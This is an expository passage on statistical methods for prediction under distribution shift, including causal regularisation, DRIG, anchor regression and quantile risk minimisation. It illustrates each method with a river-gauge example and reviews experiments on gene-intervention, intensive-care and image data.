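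These results are weaker evidence than the perfect scores suggest. The 1,000 resamples all reuse the same Wednesdays, and the 25 yeast models share most of their training data. Neither test involved shifts stronger than those in training, since Wednesdays have ordinary weather and the held-out deletions are of the same kind as the others. Most importantly, neither comparison included pooled least squares. The causal Dantzig is the noisiest point on the path, so beating it shows that stopping short of it helps, but not that using a penalty is better than using none.

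### A test on 417 unseen gene interventions

Berarducci and colleagues made the missing comparison with pooled least squares in 2026. They used data on human retinal cells in which researchers had suppressed one gene at a time, and predicted the activity of one highly expressed gene from nine others. The reference environment contained 11,485 cells in which no gene had been targeted. The shifted environment pooled 1,120 cells in which one of four predictor genes had been targeted. The test environments were 417 interventions not used in training.

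| Training cells per environment | Selected $\lambda$ | Environments where pooled least squares had the lower error |
|---|---|---|
| 11,485 and 1,120 | 1.93 | 75.3% |
| 100 and 100 | 0.28 | 22.8% |

With the full data, causal regularisation therefore did worse in about 314 of the 417 environments. Berarducci and colleagues attribute this to pooled least squares being precise in a large sample and to many test environments being similar to the training data. By an approximate classification, 121 environments had second moments within the average of the two training environments, where pooling has the best guarantee. Another 77 were inside the larger set that $\lambda = 1.93$ protects.

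The similarity can explain only part of the result. Even if pooling won in all 121 of the similar environments, it must also have won in at least 193 of the other 296. Neither method had any guarantee in 219 of the environments, because these were outside both sets.

However, the theory predicts many small losses. In the river example, the predictor for $\lambda = 1.93$ has a higher risk than pooling whenever the gauge's shift variance is below 0.9. Its risk is 0.07 higher when there is no shift and 0.70 lower when the shift variance is 10. If most interventions barely disturb the observed genes, a predictor of this kind will lose most comparisons but still have the smaller worst error.

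The distribution of the differences fits this pattern. With the full data, most differences were close to zero and slightly favoured pooling, but causal regularisation was much better in a few environments. For a method designed to limit the worst error, those few environments matter more than how often it wins. Berarducci and colleagues show these environments in plots but do not report each method's largest error, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

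The reversal with 100 cells per environment is more puzzling. They suggest that pooled least squares suffers from sampling error in small samples and that the penalty helps by using the differences between environments. But the penalty normally increases sampling error; in the river example, $\lambda = 0.28$ raises the variance of the estimated gauge weight by about 11%. A penalty this small also corresponds to a shift strength of only 0.64 under the original shift model, so it offers less protection than minimising the worst observed risk.

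Chance could have played a large part in this result. All 417 comparisons use the same pair of predictors, fitted to a single subsample. If the 100 cells from each environment happened to give poor pooled coefficients, pooling would do worse in most test environments at once. Repeating the experiment with many subsamples would show whether the advantage is real. The choice of $\lambda$ was probably unstable too. If this analysis also used ten folds, each held-out fold contained only ten cells per environment for estimating nine coefficients.

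Even so, the plots again show the largest gains where pooling did worst, including in some environments outside the protected set. Most other differences were small.

### DRIG on the same cells

Shen and colleagues had earlier used these cells to test DRIG, which penalises the average difference in risk from a reference environment. Their training data were more varied, combining the same 11,485 reference cells with ten further environments of 100 to 500 cells, one for each observed gene. They tested DRIG on the 50 interventions, out of several hundred on other genes, where least squares fitted to the reference cells did worst.

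DRIG's largest error over the 50 environments fell as its penalty $\gamma$ increased, but changed little once $\gamma$ exceeded about 5. The other quantiles of the error also fell. Anchor regression showed a similar pattern, but its largest error was generally higher. Group DRO did worse than either method did with a positive penalty. Shen and colleagues conclude that the interventions changed variances as well as means, and that anchor regression cannot exploit the changes in variance.

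Testing only on environments where least squares had failed gives an advantage to any method that departs from it, so the results do not conflict with the 75.3% that favoured pooling. Together, the experiment on difficult environments and the one on all environments suggest that the penalty helps in a minority of environments, where the errors are large. The selection has less effect on the comparison between DRIG and anchor regression, because neither method determined which environments were included.

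The flat curve above $\gamma = 5$ suggests that once the penalty is large enough, its exact value may not matter much for the worst error. Shen and colleagues also make this point, but they find that the choice can matter a great deal for particular interventions.

The ranking was similar on intensive-care data. The training set contained 784 patients from four regions of the United States, and the test set contained 67 patients from a Boston hospital. The methods predicted a patient's average heart rate on the third day of the stay from 31 characteristics. DRIG had a lower error than group DRO and anchor regression over a range of penalties, and neither of those two improved on pooled least squares. DRIG's main guarantee did not apply, because no region had the smallest second moments in every direction. The result is also rather uncertain because there were only 67 test patients.

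### A light tunnel with known causes

In their other experiment, Berarducci and colleagues tested whether causal regularisation identifies the right causes. They used a causal chamber, a physical device built so that researchers know which variables affect which. In this chamber, a light source shines through two polarisers onto several sensors. The response was the infrared intensity measured at one sensor. This intensity has five direct causes: the red, green and blue settings of the light source and two small lamps near the sensor. Another 12 measured variables are not direct causes.

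The data had 53 environments of 1,000 observations each, which form 1,378 pairs. The model fitted to each pair had a curve with three coefficients for each of the 17 variables, and each curve was tested at the 5% level for whether its three coefficients were all zero. Cross-validation chose a positive penalty in 857 pairs and a penalty of zero in the other 521, where the method was therefore identical to pooled least squares.

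| Average over the 857 pairs | Pooled least squares | Causal regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct causes detected, out of 5 | 3.23 | 3.19 |
| Other variables wrongly selected, out of 12 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Share of selected variables that are direct causes | 44% | 47.5% |

The penalty reduced false positives by about 0.5 per pair, and the method still detected almost as many causes. Berarducci and colleagues report a p-value of about $10^{-12}$ for the improvement in false positives, but they treat the pairs as separate experiments. Each environment belongs to 52 pairs, so the evidence is weaker than this p-value indicates. Larger estimated standard errors could also explain part of the improvement, since they make every variable less likely to be identified as a cause.

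Neither method was reliable in absolute terms. A test at the 5% level should wrongly select about 0.6 of 12 irrelevant variables, not four. One possible reason is that the curves were too simple for the physics of the device. The tests also don't account for choosing $\lambda$ from the same data.

None of the measured variables is an effect of the response, so causal regularisation had little to correct. Berarducci and colleagues explain the modest gain in the same way. The penalty did little harm in this experiment, where it was hardly needed, but the experiment did not test prediction in new environments.

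### Choosing the shift strength

Shen and colleagues write that the penalty has to come from domain expertise when there are no data from the place where the model will be used. The same is true of the radius in most distributionally robust methods. The shift strength has the advantage of a concrete meaning. An engineer may not know the right $\lambda$, but may be able to say whether a gauge in another river could have ten times the error variance seen so far.

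An analyst who can name a plausible $s$, meaning how strong future shifts may be, can still use cross-validation, but with the held-out value of $R_0 + sR_\Delta$ as the criterion instead of the held-out risk difference. Cross-validation then selects the $\lambda$ with the lowest estimated worst-case risk at that strength. For large $s$ this criterion is noisy, because it multiplies the error in $R_\Delta$ by $s$.

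With several environments, another option is to leave out one whole environment at a time and choose the penalty that gives the best predictions on the left-out environments, as Londschien and colleagues did with hospital databases. Unlike ordinary cross-validation folds, this measures how well the model predicts after a real change of environment. It assumes that a new hospital differs from the training hospitals about as much as they differ from one another. It also cannot be used for causal regularisation with two environments, because leaving one out removes the difference between them that the penalty uses.

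Predictors from the target population can reveal the strength of the shift directly. Shen and colleagues' extension DRIG-A chooses non-negative weights $\tilde\omega_e$ so that

$$M_0 + \sum_e \tilde\omega_e\,(M_e - M_0)$$

is as close as possible to the target's second-moment matrix. Here $M_e$ is again the joint second-moment matrix of environment $e$, and $M_0$ is that of the reference. The sum of the weights then gives the penalty $\gamma$. If the target has no recorded outcomes, the method compares only the entries for the predictors.

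In the river example, the gauge reading has a mean square of 3 in the reference environment and 4 in the shifted one. If the mean square is 7 at a new river, the weight is 4, which corresponds to $s = 4$ and a coefficient of $1/6$ on the gauge. The risk there is 0.83, compared with 1.16 for pooling and 1 for the causal parameter.

This calculation assumes that only the gauge has changed. The mean square would also be 7 if the gauge worked normally and the river's own noise had variance 5. The best gauge weight would then be $5/6$, with a risk of 0.83, while the chosen weight of $1/6$ would have a risk of 3.5. Rainfall and gauge readings alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because their second moments are the same in both, but a few measurements of the river level could.

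Shen and colleagues tested the use of such measurements by combining their 50 difficult cell environments into one target population. With fairly few labelled cells, DRIG-A predicted better than the methods that used only training data, including DRIG with a fixed penalty of 10. A more flexible version, DRIG-A+, replaces the single penalty with a matrix, most of which it estimates from unlabelled data. It predicted better than DRIG-A, and also better than least squares fitted to the target's own data until there were enough labelled cells for least squares to catch up.

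## Shifts that the training environments do not reveal

A larger penalty in causal regularisation protects against stronger shifts, but only in directions in which the predictors moved during training. Suppose the river has a main gauge $X_2$ and a spare gauge $X_3$:

$$Y = X_1 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + \varepsilon_2, \qquad X_3 = Y + \varepsilon_3 .$$

Rainfall $X_1$ and all the noise terms have variance 1. The training data come from a reference environment and from one where a fault adds variance 1 to the main gauge. The spare gauge works normally in both. The risk difference is then $\beta_2^2$, so the penalty acts only on the main gauge's weight. For shift strength $s$, the solution is

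$$\frac{1}{2s+3}\,\big(1+s,\ 1,\ 1+s\big).$$

The table gives the risk with no fault and with a fault of variance 10 in either gauge.

| Predictor | Weights on $X_1, X_2, X_3$ | No fault | Fault in main gauge | Fault in spare gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares ($s = 1/2$) | 0.38, 0.25, 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.75 |
| Causal regularisation, $s = 10$ | 0.48, 0.04, 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 2.75 |
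| Infinite penalty | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Causal parameter | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even an infinite penalty leaves a weight of 1/2 on each of the rainfall and the spare gauge. If the spare gauge later develops a fault of variance $a$, the risk is $1/2 + a/4$, which is 3 at $a = 10$, compared with 1 for the causal parameter. The penalty does worse than pooling here because it moves weight from the gauge that failed in training to the one that did not. More data from the same two environments would not change this.

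### What the data leave open

In this situation, the training data do not determine how badly a predictor could do. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (NeurIPS 2024), work out the best guarantee any method could still give. They use the same linear shift model as causal regularisation, with an unshifted reference environment, and measure each shift by its total effect on the covariates.

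As with the causal Dantzig, the training data determine the causal parameter $\beta_c$ only in the directions of the training shifts. Let $\beta_S$ be the part of $\beta_c$ in those directions. Adding any vector perpendicular to those directions to $\beta_S$ gives a causal parameter that fits the data equally well, once the correlations between the noise terms are adjusted to match. In the river example, the data show that the main gauge's causal coefficient is zero but do not determine the other two. The data would also fit a model in which a rise in the spare gauge's reading makes the river rise. An engineer can rule out that model because a gauge's reading does not affect the river, but biologists often cannot rule out that a gene affects the outcome they are studying.

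Suppose the second moments of a future shift are at most $sM + uRR^\top$. The matrix $M$ covers directions seen in training, and the columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors in new directions, where the shift has strength $u$. Kostin and colleagues take the worst case over all such shifts and over all causal parameters that fit the data. This would be infinite without some limit on the causal parameter, so they assume that its length is at most $C$. The part that the data leave open then has length at most $C_u = \sqrt{C^2 - \|\beta_S\|^2}$, and the worst-case risk of a predictor $\beta$ is

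$$R_0(\beta) + s\,(\beta-\beta_S)^\top M(\beta-\beta_S) + u\,\big(C_u + \|R^\top\beta\|\big)^2 .$$

The first two terms are the usual worst-case risk for shifts in known directions. The last term arises because, in the worst case, the unknown causal coefficients point opposite to the predictor's weights.

### A predictor that abstains

Minimising this expression gives the best possible guarantee. If $u$ is large enough, the best predictor has $R^\top\beta = 0$, so it gives no weight to the new directions, which Kostin and colleagues describe as abstaining. For smaller $u$, the predictor keeps some weight on these directions because the information in them is useful when the shift is weak.

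In the river example, let $C = 1$, and suppose the protection against faults in the main gauge is so strong that the main gauge gets zero weight. The best weight on the spare gauge is then $(1-u)/(2+u)$ for $u$ up to 1, and zero for larger $u$.

| Strength $u$ of the new shift | Best weight on spare gauge | Best guaranteed risk | Guaranteed risk if the weight stays at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
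| 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 11.00 | 23.00 |

Even the best guarantee gets worse in proportion to $u$, because the spare gauge might be a true cause that the predictor ignores. In the actual river the gauge is not a cause, so the abstaining predictor coincides with the causal parameter and its risk stays at 1. The guaranteed risk is 11 rather than 1 because the guarantee must allow for the possibility that the gauge is a cause.

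The general theorem gives a threshold above which abstaining is certain to be optimal. This threshold is conservative. In this example it is about 22, but abstaining is already optimal from $u = 1$.

The analyst has to choose $C$ and cannot check it against the training data. A larger $C$ makes abstaining optimal at a smaller $u$, starting from $u = 1/C$ in the example. The theorem also requires the new directions to be perpendicular to the old ones. A fault in the spare gauge would not meet this condition if rainfall had also shifted in training, because rainfall moves all three predictors together. The analyst would then have to protect against a larger set of shifts that does split into perpendicular old and new directions.

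To compute the predictor from data, Kostin and colleagues first estimate the directions in which the covariates' second moments changed. They then estimate $\beta_S$ with anchor regression or DRIG at a very large penalty, keep only its component in those directions, and minimise the sample version of the worst-case risk. Sampling error makes every direction appear to shift slightly, so the method needs a way to separate real shifts from noise, such as a known number of shifted directions.

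### Anchor regression and pooled least squares

For a fixed predictor, the worst-case risk rises with $u$ at the rate $(C_u + \|R^\top\beta\|)^2$. In the river example, the rate is 1 for the abstaining predictor, 1.89 for pooled least squares and 2.25 for the infinite penalty. Anchor regression, which protects against mean shifts in the training directions, generally also keeps some weight in the new directions. Kostin and colleagues prove that it is close to optimal when the new shift is very weak but falls short when the shift is strong. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang add in a 2025 version of *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* that anchor regression still gives the best guarantee if it puts no weight on the new directions.

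Their simulation had 15 predictors and six training environments with different mean shifts, plus a reference. Among the causal parameters that fitted the training data, they chose one that was especially unfavourable to least squares. When the test shifts stayed in the six training directions, the errors of anchor regression and the new method levelled off as the shifts grew, while the error of pooled least squares kept rising. When they added shifts in two new directions, all three errors rose linearly, but the new method's rose much more slowly. The new method came close to the theoretical limit, though it was given the correct value of $u$.

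In a test on gene activity in single cells, Kostin and colleagues did not choose the causal parameter in this way. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from that of the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data were 10,691 ordinary cells and 20 cells in which one of the three predictor genes had been suppressed. The test data combined more cells with that same gene suppressed and cells with one of the other two predictors suppressed. The second group made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the test cells.

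With no new interventions, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors. At all three higher shares of new interventions, they did worse than pooled least squares, as the infinite penalty does when the spare gauge fails. The new method did best at these shares, and its lead grew as the share rose. These errors are averages over 84 combinations of response and training data, so they do not show the largest errors. All three robust methods used a fixed penalty of 50, and a smaller one might have narrowed the gap.

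### Performance with a stated probability

Guarding against every shift that the data cannot rule out is expensive if most of them never happen. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose a less strict goal. They treat the training and future environments as independent draws from one distribution, so the risk $R_e(f)$ of a predictor $f$ in a new environment is a random quantity. Quantile risk minimisation solves

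$$\min_{f,\,t}\ t \quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(R_e(f) \le t\big) \ge \alpha .$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, for example, it minimises the risk level that the predictor does not exceed in at least 90% of environments. Setting $\alpha = 1$ minimises the worst-case risk, ignoring environments with probability zero, and $\alpha = 0.5$ minimises the median risk.

In the river with only the main gauge, the risk increases with the fault variance $a$. The method therefore chooses the predictor that is best for the $\alpha$-quantile of $a$, so the user chooses a probability instead of a shift strength. But the size of the risks beyond the quantile does not affect the result. Suppose again that nine places in ten have a normal gauge and the tenth has a fault variance of 10. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the method gives the gauge a weight of 1/2, with a risk of 0.5 in the nine places and 3 in the tenth. At any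 higher $\alpha$ the weight drops to 1/12, and the risks are 0.85 and 0.92. The superquantile, which averages the risks beyond the quantile, would already give a weight of 1/12 at $\alpha = 0.9$.

In practice, the analyst has only one estimated risk per training environment. Eastwood and colleagues place a small normal curve around each and take the quantile of the resulting smooth distribution, whose tail extends beyond the largest observed risk. If they instead fit a single normal distribution to the risks, the objective becomes

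$$\text{mean risk} + \Phi^{-1}(\alpha) \times \text{standard deviation of the risks},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the normal quantile, 1.28 for $\alpha = 0.9$ and 2.33 for $\alpha = 0.99$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the second term dominates and forces the risks to be equal, much like the variance penalty in risk extrapolation. Under conditions that include equal noise in the response, the limit is the causal parameter. But equal training risks do not reveal a gauge that has never failed. In the river with two gauges, the limit still gives the spare gauge a weight of 1/2.

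### How many environments it takes

The generalisation bound has two error terms, $\epsilon_1$ in the risk level and $\epsilon_2$ in the probability. A new environment's risk is at most the estimated $\alpha$-quantile plus $\epsilon_1$, with probability at least about $\alpha - \epsilon_2$. This guarantee holds with high probability for every predictor in the class at once. More observations per environment reduce $\epsilon_1$, but only more environments reduce $\epsilon_2$. If the risks have a bounded density, $\epsilon_2$ shrinks roughly like $m^{-1/3}$ for $m$ environments, so halving it takes about eight times as many environments.

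The bound's constants are too large for practical use. Even in the most favourable case, with unlimited observations and no allowance for searching over predictors, the bound requires about 130,000 environments to reduce $\epsilon_2$ to 0.05 with 95% confidence.

A simpler calculation gives a more realistic minimum number of environments. If the predictor is fixed in advance, the analyst can use its largest risk over $m$ randomly drawn environments as an upper limit. The analyst needs $m = 29$ to be 95% confident that this limit holds in at least 90% of all environments, and $m = 299$ for at least 99%. With five hospitals, a claim about the 99% quantile depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the tail.

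### Results on images and molecules

Eastwood and colleagues first simulated the river model with one gauge, whose noise level varied randomly across 1,000 environments. Each choice of $\alpha$ gave the lowest risk at the matching quantile, and the coefficients approached the causal ones as $\alpha$ approached 1. The estimated quantiles became less accurate with fewer environments.

The largest test on photographs used iWildCam, where the task is to identify animal species and each camera is an environment. Training used 243 cameras and testing used 48. The table shows the loss over the test cameras.

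| Method | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.29 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, $\alpha = 0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

The versions with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $0.99$ were best at their own quantiles, although with 48 cameras the 99% quantile depends on the worst one or two. Both versions also improved the mean, and $\alpha = 0.9$ had a lower median than $\alpha = 0.5$, so part of the gain probably came from better training in general and not from the choice of quantile.

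On a set of molecules with 44,930 training environments, the mean loss was slightly higher than with ordinary training (0.053 against 0.051 at $\alpha = 0.99$), but the largest loss fell from 16.04 to 7.16. The test environments contained 3.6 molecules on average, so the largest loss may be due more to a few difficult molecules than to a difficult environment.

With few environments, $\alpha$ cannot be interpreted as a probability. On the coloured-digit task, which has two training environments, the researchers tried values of $\alpha$ from $1 - e^{-100}$ to $1 - e^{-1000}$ and selected among them using data from the test environment. Two environments are too few to estimate such a probability, so $\alpha$ was only a penalty weight. The method reached an accuracy of 71.4% on this task, compared with 27.9% for ordinary training and 71.6% for the variance penalty. On five image benchmarks with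 four or six environments each, its average accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training and 64.6% for the best alternative.

### Random draws or deliberate faults

Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that environments are rarely independent random draws, since hospitals, for example, share funders and suppliers. They suggest making the assumption of independent draws more realistic by sampling environments at random, such as by training a model on data from 100 randomly chosen American hospitals and then using it in all American hospitals.

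Random sampling would also make the absence of a shift informative. If none of 100 randomly chosen rivers has a faulty spare gauge, an analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all rivers do. Suppose such a fault has variance 10 and occurs in a share $p$ of rivers. The predictor with weights of 1/2 then has an average risk of $0.5 + 2.5p$, which is at most 0.58 for $p$ up to 3% and stays below the causal parameter's risk of 1 until $p$ reaches 20%. Using the causal parameter instead would double the risk in every normal river to avoid a rare failure, which makes sense only if squared error greatly understates the harm of that failure.

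This reasoning does not apply to rivers outside the sampled population, or to a later change that affects all the rivers, such as a new model of gauge. It also fails if someone wants to mislead the forecast. Kostin and colleagues give malicious attacks as a reason to use a strict worst case. An attacker would have good reason to tamper with the spare gauge because it has never failed and the predictor relies on it, so the chance of an attack could not be estimated from its record in 100 rivers.
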